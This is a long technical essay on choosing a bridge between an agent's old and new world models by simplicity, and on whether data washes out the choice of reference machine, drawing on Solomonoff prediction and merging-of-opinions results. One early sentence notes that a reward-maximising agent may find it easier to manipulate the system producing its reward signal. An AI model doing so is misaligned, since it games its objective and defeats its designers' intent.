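# Whether accumulating data washes out the choice of reference machine when selecting a bridge between world models

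## What is a bridge between world models, and where does a reference machine enter?

A bridge between world models is a map that lets an agent apply its values from an old model of the world to the states of a new one. A world model, or ontology, is a set of possible states with rules for how they change and what the agent observes in each. Agents often revise their models, and most revisions don't change their goals, as when a robot learns of one more locked door. But if an agent's values are defined over the old model's states and a revision replaces those states, the values no longer apply to anything in the new model.

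This is usually called an ontological crisis. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent has learned nothing that counts against its goal, but it can no longer work out which states satisfy it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they model, treats the crisis as part of a wider problem. Models at different levels of detail do not line up perfectly and may contradict each other, so an agent that uses several of them has to translate between them.

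Defining the agent's values over its own inputs avoids the problem, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same however the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way, maximising the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and it may be easier for the agent to manipulate the system that produces the signal. He wants the values to be defined over states of the world, so the agent needs a bridge.

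### Valuing new states through old ones

Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and u the utility function, which assigns a number to every state of O₀. A bridge φ maps each state of O₁ to the corresponding state of O₀. It runs from new to old, even though the agent is moving from old to new, so that u can be applied to its output. The value of a new state s is therefore u(φ(s)), and the utility function on O₁ is the composition u∘φ.

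De Blanc lets φ be probabilistic, so that a new state may correspond to a spread of old states. The value of a new state is then an average:

(u∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(r given s) · u(r), summed over the old states r.

If φ matches a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 7. When O₀ has n₀ states and O₁ has n₁, the bridge is an n₀ × n₁ matrix whose columns each sum to one.

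Under this scheme, everything the agent wants in the new model depends on φ. If two new states have the same column, they get the same value, whatever the agent later learns about how they differ. Sometimes the new theory supplies the bridge, as when special relativity specified how its velocities relate to the old ones. An agent that has learned its new model from raw data may have no such account. It then has two models that both describe its experience, and must choose φ from a large number of matrices of the right shape.

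### De Blanc's search for φ

De Blanc uses a simple class of world models called finite state models, which have a finite set of hidden states. At each time step, the model takes in a motor symbol (the agent's action), moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and outputs a sensor symbol with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and an output matrix A, which gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state, completely specify the model. De Blanc assumes that both models share the same motor and sensor symbols, which makes it possible to compare them, because these symbols belong to the agent's body and not to its theory.

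He wants a bridge to depend on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they are the same model under different labels, the bridge should be an isomorphism. If they are nearly isomorphic, the bridge should be nearly an isomorphism. He expects near-isomorphism to be a relevant case, since both models are meant to describe the same reality.

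An isomorphism has an inverse. De Blanc therefore searches for two matrices at once: φ from new to old, and a companion from old to new that he writes φ⁻¹, although it need only be a rough inverse. The pair should make this quantity as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(In the printed formula the two sensor terms carry an additional outer factor, which gives matrices whose sizes do not fit. The form above follows de Blanc's description in prose.)

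D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the two are identical and infinite when q assigns zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p. De Blanc treats each column of a matrix as a distribution and sums the divergences over the columns. He takes the models' own matrices as the true distributions and the matrices that pass through the bridge as the approximations.

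The transition terms measure how well each model can simulate the other. Read from right to left, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ translates a state of the new model into the old model, applies the old model's prediction for action x, and translates the result back. If the bridge is good, the result is close to T₁ˣ, the new model's own prediction. The sum with T₀ˣ in front tests how well the new model simulates the old one in the same way. Computer scientists call this sort of mutual simulation bisimulation. The sensor terms check whether a state and its translation produce the same observations.

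### Four squares become five

De Blanc tried the method on one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's intuition, which is hard to dispute, is that the agent should now stand at the right end of the longer corridor. He allows, as a stretch, that it might stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than expected.

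With two actions, the objective comes to 27 comparisons of columns. De Blanc minimised it by hill climbing, a search that starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search found several local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
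| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends map to the ends, the squares next to them map to their old counterparts, and the new middle square splits almost evenly between the two old middle squares.

The objective explains why. At the left end, the new model predicts the "left end" signal with certainty, and only old square 1 produces that signal, so the sensor term penalises any probability that φ moves elsewhere. The right end works the same way. The three squares between the ends all give the signal "neither", as do old squares 2 and 3, so φ's own sensor term allows any split of their probability between those two old squares. Only the transition terms affect the split, and for the middle square they favour both sides equally. Flipping both corridors left to right and exchanging the two actions and the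 two end signals leaves the total unchanged, so any solution has a mirror image with exactly the same score. The figures 0.503 and 0.496 suggest that the search was converging on one half each, though a bridge could also send the middle square entirely to either side.

De Blanc observes that applying φ and then φ⁻¹, or the reverse, comes close to changing nothing, so the agent can nearly recover its initial information after a round trip. This is a fair description for most squares, but it overstates the recovery for the middle one. When the middle square is translated into the old model and back, the probability of returning to the middle is 0.276, while the probabilities of landing on its two neighbours are 0.360 and 0.355. The position is lost because the old model's corridor has four squares, none of which is exactly halfway.

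Composed with this φ, the old utility function gives 1 to the rightmost of the five squares and 0 to the rest, as we would expect. This goal was easy to carry over because the sensors identify the right end, so any bridge that respects the sensors gets it right, however it divides the middle square. If the agent had wanted to stand in old square 2 instead, new square 2 would be worth 1 and the middle square 0.503. The 0.503 comes entirely from the part of the matrix that the sensors leave open. A bridge that sent the middle square wholly to old square 3 would give it a value of 0.

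De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it covers only one class of models and is not computationally tractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change or when the two models use time steps of different sizes. More important for what follows, his objective scores only fit, with no term for simplicity. A bridge with an intricate pattern of probabilities and one that can be written on a single line therefore score the same if their divergences are equal. When several bridges share the best score, the method gives no reason to prefer any of them, and hill climbing returns whichever it happens to reach.

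One proposal is to break such ties by simplicity, choosing the bridge with the shortest description among those that fit equally well. This is attractive, and people often do something similar when comparing scientific theories, but it requires a language in which to write the descriptions.

### Description length and the machine behind it

The length of a thing's shortest complete description is a reasonable measure of its complexity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) introduces this measure with two numbers, each a thousand digits long. One consists of random digits, and its shortest complete description is more or less the number itself. The other is a thousand 9s in a row, and the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it fully in about twenty-five characters.

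To make this exact, one replaces descriptions in English with computer programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other when its input includes an encoding of the machine to imitate. Fix one universal machine U and call it the reference machine. In effect it is a programming language. The description length of an object x on that machine is

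K_U(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p such that U(p) = x.

The object can be a string, a number or a matrix, as long as the machine outputs an agreed binary encoding of it. A bridge qualifies if its probabilities have finite precision. Programs here are self-delimiting, meaning the machine can tell from the program alone where it ends. As Bédard (2025) explains in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, no working program is then the beginning of another, so the numbers 2^(−K_U(x)) sum to at most one over all objects x. They can therefore serve as prior probabilities that give simpler objects more weight.

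Description lengths do depend on U. A program that is short in LISP may be long in Python. The result that limits the damage is the invariance theorem, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, credit to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who reached it independently in the 1960s. For any two reference machines U and V there is a number c such that

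|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. Putting it in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. In the version that Bédard proves, U reads the index number i of the machine to imitate and then the program to run on it, and a self-delimiting code for i is one bit longer than twice the length of i. The same argument with U and V exchanged bounds the difference from the other side. The bound c is the machine constant for the pair.

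Bédard notes that the theorem covers only universal machines that can imitate any given machine with a fixed number of extra bits. His example of a universal machine that fails this condition reads its programs in unary, as long rows of 1s, so its descriptions are longer than necessary by far more than a constant. From here on, "reference machine" means a universal machine that meets the condition.

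The theorem puts no limit on c across all pairs of machines. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that any string, however complex on U, has a description length of 1 on some other universal machine, because a designer can build the string into the hardware. They consider such machines pathological but concede that nobody has rigorously defined a natural one. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He remarked that, on that assumption, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is unique for practical purposes.

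Figures for actual languages support his view fairly well. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, proved what he describes as the first concrete instance of the theorem, for two very small programming languages. Descriptions in binary lambda calculus are at most 130 bits longer than descriptions in binary combinatory logic, and those in binary combinatory logic are at most 617 bits longer than those in binary lambda calculus. Less compact designs need more bits. Tromp notes that the universal Turing machine Roger Penrose constructed in *The Emperor's New Mind* takes 5,495 bits to encode.

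### The rule, and the question it raises

The selection rule under examination combines simplicity with fit. Choose the bridge φ that minimises

K_U(φ) + M(φ),

where M(φ) is the misfit of the bridge, in bits. A longer description is worth having only if it reduces the misfit by more than it adds in length. Between bridges that fit equally well, the shorter one wins.

The rule closely resembles the minimum description length principle, which is used in statistics to choose hypotheses. In the simple form that *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) reproduces, the principle is to minimise L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of a description of the hypothesis H and L(D|H) is the length of the data D when encoded with the help of H. Ties are normal here too. For instance, the sum always reaches its minimum at the useless hypothesis that allows exactly the observed data and nothing else, since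 all the information is then in L(H) and the second part is empty. *Algorithmic Statistics* breaks ties by choosing, among the models that give a shortest possible two-part description, the one that is itself shortest to describe.

For bridges, M(φ) could be either of two different quantities. The first is De Blanc's objective, with logarithms to base 2 and the best available rough inverse filled in. It compares two finished models, matrix against matrix, and doesn't include the number of observations the agent has made, so more data can change it only by changing the models. The second follows the statistical rule more closely. It is the number of bits the agent needs to encode its observations when it uses the bridge to predict them, and it grows with every observation that the bridge predicts badly. With this second choice, the rule also has a Bayesian reading, because minimising the sum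 is equivalent to maximising a prior of 2^(−K_U(φ)) times the probability that the bridge gives to the data.

Since the agent already has both models, it might seem more natural to count only what the bridge adds to them. The conditional description length does this by measuring the shortest program that produces φ when given O₀ and O₁ as input. Using it doesn't change the role of the reference machine, because the invariance theorem holds in the same form for conditional lengths.

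So the reference machine enters through K_U(φ). De Blanc wanted the structure of the two models alone to determine the bridge, but under this rule the choice of programming language, which is not part of either model, can also affect the answer.

Whether a change of reference machine can reverse the ranking of two bridges depends on the difference between their description lengths. Suppose φ₁ and φ₂ fit equally well, and φ₁ has the shorter description on machine U. Moving to machine V can lengthen the description of φ₁ by up to c bits and shorten that of φ₂ by up to c bits, so the gap between them can shift by as much as 2c. With Tromp's separate bounds for the two directions, the largest possible shift is 130 + 617 = 747 bits. If the gap is larger than the largest possible shift, both machines rank the bridges in the same order. If it is smaller, the order may reverse. Two bridges form a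 near-tie if they fit equally well and a change of machine can reverse their order.

Seven hundred bits is a lot for an example as small as the corridor. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to assign each of the five new squares to one of the four old ones, so ten bits are enough to pick any of them from a list. The machine constant could therefore outweigh every difference in complexity among these assignments. It is only an upper bound, and two sensible languages may well agree about objects this small, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The constant causes problems mainly for short objects, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) stresses for short strings in general.

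Long bridges don't help much either, because only the difference between their lengths matters when choosing between them. Two bridges of about a million bits each can differ by three bits, and then a machine constant of a few hundred bits is as troublesome as it was in the corridor. Bédard considers the constant irrelevant for large enough strings, and Kolmogorov's remark about *War and Peace* is similar. Both are right about the question they have in mind, how complex a given object is, because a few hundred bits are negligible beside several million.

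Sequence prediction depends on U in the same way at first, but predictors that start with different reference machines come to agree as data accumulate. An agent that has to choose a bridge also keeps collecting data. Does that data make the choice of machine harmless here too?

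## Why does the choice of machine fade in Solomonoff prediction?

Changing the reference machine can add at most a fixed amount to a sequence predictor's total error, so the average effect per prediction shrinks as data accumulate. Ray Solomonoff, one of the three discoverers of the invariance theorem, asked how probable it is that the next bit of a sequence is a 1, given the bits before it. The problem is very general, since the bits might encode the weather or the colours of emeralds. Some process μ produces the bits and assigns a probability to every finite string of them. μ is unknown and assumed only to be computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, since any physical system we know of seems to satisfy it.

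### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's solution starts with a reference machine U that runs on random input. Toss a fair coin for each bit of the program, and let the machine print its output bit by bit, possibly forever. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output on U begins with x.

A program is minimal if removing its last bit would stop it from producing x. A given ten-bit program comes up with probability 1 in 1,024, and a given eleven-bit program with half that probability, so short programs get the most weight. M_U is the standard example of a universal prior.

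The probability that a 1 follows x is M_U(x1)/M_U(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added to the end. Each program contributes to the forecast until it prints a wrong bit. Each program is deterministic, but M_U can also predict random processes. Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that M_U agrees up to a constant factor with a weighted average over all computable distributions, with each distribution ν weighted by 2^(−K_U(ν)).

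Some programs stop printing after x, so the probabilities of the next bit can sum to slightly less than one, though this doesn't affect the bound below. M_U is not computable, and Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that its computable approximations need not converge with one another.

### How the bound works

The proof starts from a property called dominance. Let K_U(μ) be the length of the shortest prefix that makes U imitate a machine which turns coin flips into sequences with distribution μ. If μ is a fair coin, the imitated machine just copies its input. If μ always produces zeros, the machine ignores its input and prints zeros. The chance that the first flips spell out this prefix is 2^(−K_U(μ)), and the flips after it then produce x with probability μ(x). The output can begin with x in other ways too, so

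M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−K_U(μ)) · μ(x) for every string x.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) derives dominance in this form. M_U assigns x at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, however long x becomes.

The simplest case is a deterministic μ, which produces one particular infinite sequence. M_U gives every initial segment of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K_U(μ)). Suppose the predictor always guesses the more probable bit. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when it guesses wrong, the bit that came up had a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the whole segment falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and can't fall below 2^(−K_U(μ)), so the predictor can be wrong at most K_U(μ) times. If μ has a 100-bit description, the predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses over the whole infinite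 sequence.

If μ is random, even a predictor that knows μ will make mistakes, so the relevant comparison is with that informed predictor. Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality gives

ln(μ(x)/M_U(x)) ≤ K_U(μ) ln 2.

The left side is M_U's total log-loss minus that of the informed predictor. Log-loss is a standard penalty for probabilistic forecasts, equal to −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to the bit that came up. These penalties add up along the sequence because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits. The difference in total log-loss is at most K_U(μ) ln 2 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms).

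This holds for every string, so it also holds on average over the strings that μ produces. At step t, the average gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from μ's forecast to M_U's, the same measure that de Blanc used to compare world models. Writing d_t for it and E for the average under μ, we get

Σ E[d_t] ≤ K_U(μ) ln 2, summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Because the d_t are non-negative and have a finite sum, they must shrink towards zero, so M_U's forecasts converge to μ's with probability one.

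Finally, the divergence in nats is never smaller than the squared difference between the two forecasts, summed over both possible bits:

Σ E[(M_U(0) − μ(0))² + (M_U(1) − μ(1))²] ≤ K_U(μ) ln 2,

where M_U(0) and the other three terms are the forecasts for the next bit, given the bits so far. The published constants seem to disagree about this result. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, gives ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1), while Rathmanner and Hutter give K(μ) ln 2 + O(1). Both are right, because the former counts the error on one of the two bits and the latter counts both. If the forecast for 0 is too high by some amount, the forecast for 1 is too low by about the same amount, so counting both doubles the total. The O(1) is there because these papers measure K(μ) by the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. Converting such a program into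 a prefix for coin flips takes a fixed number of extra bits.

### What a change of machine costs

Suppose we replace U with another reference machine V. As in the invariance theorem, an interpreter adds at most c bits, so K_V(μ) is at most K_U(μ) + c. The bound on the total log-loss gap therefore grows by at most c ln 2, whether there are a thousand observations or a trillion.

For example, a process might have a description length of 100 bits on U and 1,100 bits on V. This 1,000-bit difference is larger than either of the constants Tromp proved for his two small languages.

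| Upper bound | On U (100 bits) | On V (1,100 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-loss gap | 69 nats | 762 nats |
| Average gap over 1,000 observations | 0.069 nats | 0.76 nats |
| Average gap over 1,000,000 observations | 0.000069 nats | 0.00076 nats |
| Expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 10 percentage points | about 3,500 | about 38,000 |

The last row divides the bound on the squared error for one bit by 0.1², and it covers the whole infinite sequence. In a million observations, we should expect at most 0.35 percent of the forecasts to be off by at least 0.1 with U, and at most 3.8 percent with V. The ratio between the two bounds stays at eleven however much data arrives, but the average errors shrink, and so does any practical difference between the machines.

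With only a thousand observations, the guarantee for V is useless because it allows an average gap of 0.76 nats from the informed predictor. A forecaster that always predicts fifty-fifty has an average log-loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so its gap can't be larger than that. In general, the bound on the average gap beats this trivial forecaster only once the number of observed bits exceeds the description length of μ. If the machine constant alone exceeds the amount of data the agent will ever have, the theorem may give it no useful guarantee.

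We can also compare the two machines' predictors without mentioning μ. Each prior dominates the other, so M_U(x) and M_V(x) differ by a factor of at most 2^c on any string. Their total log-losses therefore never differ by more than c ln 2, even on sequences that no computable process would produce. The predictors can still disagree at many individual steps if their gains and losses cancel. Neth notes that the forecasts converge almost surely, but that there are exceptional sequences on which they don't. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins extends the almost-sure agreement to the whole future of the sequence.

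Hutter's 2007 paper shows that the square root of M_U's expected number of wrong guesses exceeds the square root of the informed predictor's by at most √(2 K_U(μ) ln 2). Suppose the informed predictor gets 250,000 bits wrong out of a million in a noisy sequence. Solomonoff's predictor is then expected to get at most about 262,000 wrong on U and 291,000 on V. Unlike the excess log-loss, the excess in wrong guesses may keep growing with the sequence, but only like the square root of its length, so as a share of all guesses it still goes to zero.

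### Green and grue machines

All of this concerns the long run. For the short run, Neth uses a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and we have already observed it, or blue and we have not. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all are grue both fit the data perfectly. But the first predicts that the next emerald will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

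If we write 0 for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, ten green emeralds give us ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines. Neth's program for ten zeros followed by ones takes six, because it needs a counter. (These are toy programs, and he doesn't claim they are the shortest.) Which hypothesis is simpler depends on which operations the language treats as basic. On some universal machines, called "gruesome", ten zeros followed by ones has the shorter description. A Solomonoff predictor that uses such a machine can predict that the eleventh emerald will be blue.

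To apply the bound, suppose these are the only two hypotheses. On the green machine, a sequence of all zeros takes 20 bits and a sequence of ten zeros followed by ones takes 40. On the grue machine, the lengths are swapped. Both hypotheses give the first ten observations probability one, so those observations don't change the odds. The green machine's predictor still gives odds of 2²⁰ to one, about a million to one, that the next observation is a zero, and the grue machine's predictor gives the same odds that it is a one.

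If the eleventh emerald is green, the grue machine's predictor has a log-loss of about 14 nats on that observation. This rules out the switching hypothesis, and the two predictors agree from then on. If the emerald is blue, the green machine's predictor has the same loss. The theorem applies equally to both machines, so it gives no reason to expect green.

A more contrived machine could also have short descriptions for sequences that switch after eleven zeros, after twelve, and so on. Its predictor would keep predicting blue emeralds for a while. But if the all-zeros sequence has a 40-bit description on that machine, the halving argument shows that the predictor can guess wrong at most 40 times, however the designer arranged the other descriptions.

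Neth accepts, for the sake of argument, that long-run convergence gives Solomonoff prediction some kind of objectivity. Following the philosopher Adam Elga, he points out that we still have no argument that green is the more reasonable prediction after finitely many green emeralds. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and the method's defenders largely concede it.

 

*Universal Learning Theory* (2011) says that the choice among "reasonable" machines makes practically no difference to the theory when the data set is large, but that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical compiler can be arbitrary. Hutter proposes putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the sequence so that it is never short.

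### When the errors fall

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so the 40 wrong guesses that the perverse machine allows need not come early. If the machine's designer gives a short description to "a billion zeros, then ones", its predictor can be right about a billion emeralds in a row and then assign a high probability to the next one being blue. In his 2003 paper, Hutter writes that "nothing can be said for which t these deviations occur".

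Even an ordinary machine shows a mild form of this. After n zeros, M_U assigns a probability of about 2^(−K_U(n)) to a 1, up to a constant factor, because a hypothesis that switches after n zeros has to specify n. This probability is higher when n has a short description. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that the predictor assigns a higher probability to a surprise after 1,000,000 identical observations than after 982,093, though the probability is tiny in both cases. Which numbers have short descriptions depends on the machine, so the machine also determines where the probability of a surprise spikes.

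Leike describes the convergence as fast, because the total number of errors is small, but also slow. Even on a computable sequence, the probability that M_U assigns to a wrong next bit goes to zero more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero. No computable bound that goes to zero can therefore guarantee how small that probability will be by a given step.

One might hope that the errors still to come depend less on the machine once the agent has seen a lot of data. There is a bound of this kind. After the observations x₁ to xₙ, the expected future error is at most

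(K_U(μ given x₁…xₙ) + K_U(n)) ln 2 + O(1).

The bound on future errors can be far smaller than the bound on total errors. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one image with a description length of a million bits. The total bound allows about a million errors. After a single copy of the image, a description of μ needs only an instruction to repeat it, and the bound on future errors becomes very small. But changing the machine can also change conditional description lengths by up to a constant, and the O(1) term contains another constant. With a sufficiently bad machine, most of the errors may still be to come.

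For any fixed machine, the forecasts converge almost surely as data accumulate, so each machine eventually gives good predictions. But there is no number of observations after which every machine does. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. Young likewise notes that a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

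### What the result depends on

The choice of machine fades because every observation tests the hypotheses. Each distribution in the mixture assigns a probability to the next bit, and its weight is multiplied by that probability when the bit arrives. The machine affects only the initial weights. It can give a false hypothesis more weight than the true one, but only by a finite factor, which shrinks whenever the true hypothesis predicts the next bit better.

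The choice of machine fades only when the hypotheses differ in what they predict. Suppose two programs print the same infinite sequence and are 20 and 30 bits long on U. The shorter one starts with 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, and the ratio is the same after a trillion observations. On another machine the ratio could be reversed, and it would be just as permanent. Because the programs are observationally equivalent, the data can't wash out the machine's influence on their relative weights. This does no harm in sequence prediction, where only the forecast matters, because both programs predict the same next bit. Hutter says the aim in this setting is to predict the next symbol well, without having to identify the true environment.

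For the effect of the machine choice to fade, observations also have to keep coming whatever the predictor does. A wrong forecast about emeralds doesn't stop the next emerald from correcting it. But when an agent chooses its own actions, its prior may lead it to avoid the observations that would correct it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) finds that although prediction works for any choice of universal machine, no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, the reward-maximising agent that uses a universal prior. AIXI doesn't explore enough, so it retains the bias of its prior indefinitely.

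## When do Bayesians with different priors come to agree?

Two Bayesians who watch the same data come to agree about the future if neither has ruled out anything the other considers possible. Blackwell and Dubins proved this in 1962, and it is the general result behind the claim that priors wash out. The theorem doesn't involve programs or description lengths, so we can use it to see which features of universal priors produce the agreement, and then ask whether a choice between bridges has the same features.

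### The theorem

Let P and Q be two agents' priors over infinite sequences of observations. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. An event here is a set of sequences. It may depend on a single observation, such as "the first coin toss is heads", or on infinitely many, such as "the share of heads tends to one half", which no finite number of tosses could confirm.

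After both agents have seen the observations x₁ to xₙ, the distance between them is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event:

dₙ = sup |P(A given x₁…xₙ) − Q(A given x₁…xₙ)|, taken over all events A.

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 when the agents agree about everything and 1 when they disagree as much as possible, as when one is certain of an event that the other rules out. By the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then dₙ goes to zero with P-probability one. If Q is also absolutely continuous with respect to P, both agents are certain that dₙ will go to zero. This result is usually called merging of opinions.

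The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the ratio Zₙ = P(x₁…xₙ)/Q(x₁…xₙ), which measures how much better P has predicted the data than Q. Under Q, the ratio's expected value after the next observation equals its present value. A ratio with this property can't fluctuate forever, so Zₙ approaches some limit Z. Absolute continuity guarantees that Z is finite and positive with P-probability one. Given the data so far, the agents' probabilities for a particular future differ by the factor Z/Zₙ, which is close to one once Zₙ is near Z.

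### Two priors for one coin

In QuantEcon's main example, two agents don't know a coin's probability of heads, p. The sceptic's prior density is 8(1 − p)⁷, which gives a 1/9 chance of heads on the first toss. The optimist's is 8p⁷, which gives an 8/9 chance. Both densities are positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

After n tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by exactly 7/(n + 9). In a simulation with a true bias of 0.65, the gap after 600 tosses was about one percentage point. Agreement about the whole future takes much more data than agreement about the next observation. The distance dₙ, which covers all future tosses, had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23 after the same 600 tosses.

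The ratio Zₙ doesn't approach one here. By the end of the simulation, the optimist's prior had assigned the observed tosses about 59 times as much probability as the sceptic's, and this ratio would settle near 76 on a longer run with the same bias. The agents will never agree on how surprising the past was, but this doesn't matter for their forecasts.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. QuantEcon also ran 80 simulations with the bias drawn from the sceptic's prior, and the average distance was still 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. The slowest cases had biases below 0.004, where the optimist's prior density is so small that the optimist needs to see a great many tails to move there.

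Now suppose each agent's prior excludes all but one value of the bias. The first agent is certain that the bias is 0.30, and the second is certain that it is 0.75. Any finite run of tosses has positive probability under both priors, so neither agent ever sees anything it considered impossible. But the first is sure that the share of heads will tend to 0.30, and the second gives this probability zero. Their forecasts for the next toss stay 0.45 apart, and dₙ equals 1 at every step. If the true bias is 0.75, the first agent will still be certain that it is 0.30 after any number of tosses.

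A less rigid prior can also exclude the true bias. An agent who spreads probability evenly over biases below one half will learn from the same coin for a while, but its beliefs will then concentrate just under one half, and its forecast for heads will never exceed fifty percent.

### Why universal priors qualify

Two universal priors satisfy the theorem's condition because they contain the same hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines a weighted average over all computable processes:

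ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x), with every weight wᵢ greater than zero.

An event has probability zero under ξ only if it has probability zero under every process μᵢ in the list, whatever the sizes of the weights. So if one agent sets the weights by description length on machine U and another does so on machine V, their mixtures assign probability zero to exactly the same events. Each mixture is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and the agents' opinions merge.

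Neth reaches the same conclusion for Solomonoff's own prior M_U, using the fact that M_U(x) and M_V(x) differ by at most a constant factor on any string. The theorem requires probabilities that sum to one, and M_U's may not, so Neth assumes rescaled priors. But the rescaling factor varies from string to string, so the constant bound may not hold after rescaling, and Neth doesn't show that it does. The mixture over computable processes avoids this problem because dividing it by the sum of its weights is enough to normalize it.

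The same reasoning applies to a universal prior ξ and the true distribution μ. If μ is computable, ξ gives it positive weight, so μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ. Their forecasts for the whole future therefore merge with μ-probability one. Unlike Solomonoff's result, however, the theorem does not bound the errors along the way.

### Sequences on which agreement fails

"With P-probability one" describes what the first agent believes, and that agent may have given probability zero to the sequence that actually occurs. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that the theorem then does not settle whether the agents will agree. They quote the philosopher John Earman, who called "almost surely" a rug for hiding unpleasant facts.

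The coin with a bias of exactly 0.65 is such a case. The sceptic and the optimist each spread their probability over a continuum of biases, so both gave probability zero to the event that the share of heads tends to exactly 0.65. QuantEcon notes that the theorem doesn't cover this path and that the agreement there follows instead from the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. A third person who knew the bias was 0.65 would remain at distance 1 from both agents forever, even though all three people's forecasts for the next toss would converge.

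*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) constructs a sequence α on which a universal prior's forecasts never converge to the correct probability. The nth bit of α is 0 if appending 0 to the earlier bits gives a string to which the prior assigns a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. The sequence passes every effective test of randomness for a fair coin, so the correct forecast for each bit is one half.

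They then define a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over the sequences that come before α in alphabetical order. Wherever α has a 0, this predictor gives that 0 probability 1, because any sequence that matches α up to that point and then has a 1 comes after α. Mixing eight parts of this predictor with one part of the original prior gives another universal prior. Along α, the mixture assigns the next bit a probability of at least 2/3 at a fixed fraction of all positions, where the correct probability is 1/2.

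Hutter and Muchnik compared one prior with the truth and left open whether every universal prior fails in this way on some random sequence. Sterkenburg reports a later result that, for any two predictors of Solomonoff's type, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

I think these failures are tolerable for anyone who already accepts Solomonoff's framework, because none of the sequences is computable and every computable process assigns the whole set probability zero. The failures matter more if the world isn't computable. Sterkenburg considers the assumption of computability hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that, to his knowledge, nature is not subject to the same restrictions as statisticians.

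*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) characterizes which individual sequences guarantee agreement, for computable priors and forecasts over a finite horizon. Roughly, a sequence guarantees that a given prior will merge with all computable priors sufficiently close to it exactly when the sequence obeys a certain class of effective statistical laws that the prior implies. This replaces "almost surely" with a property of the data, but the priors must still start out close.

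### When priors rule out different things

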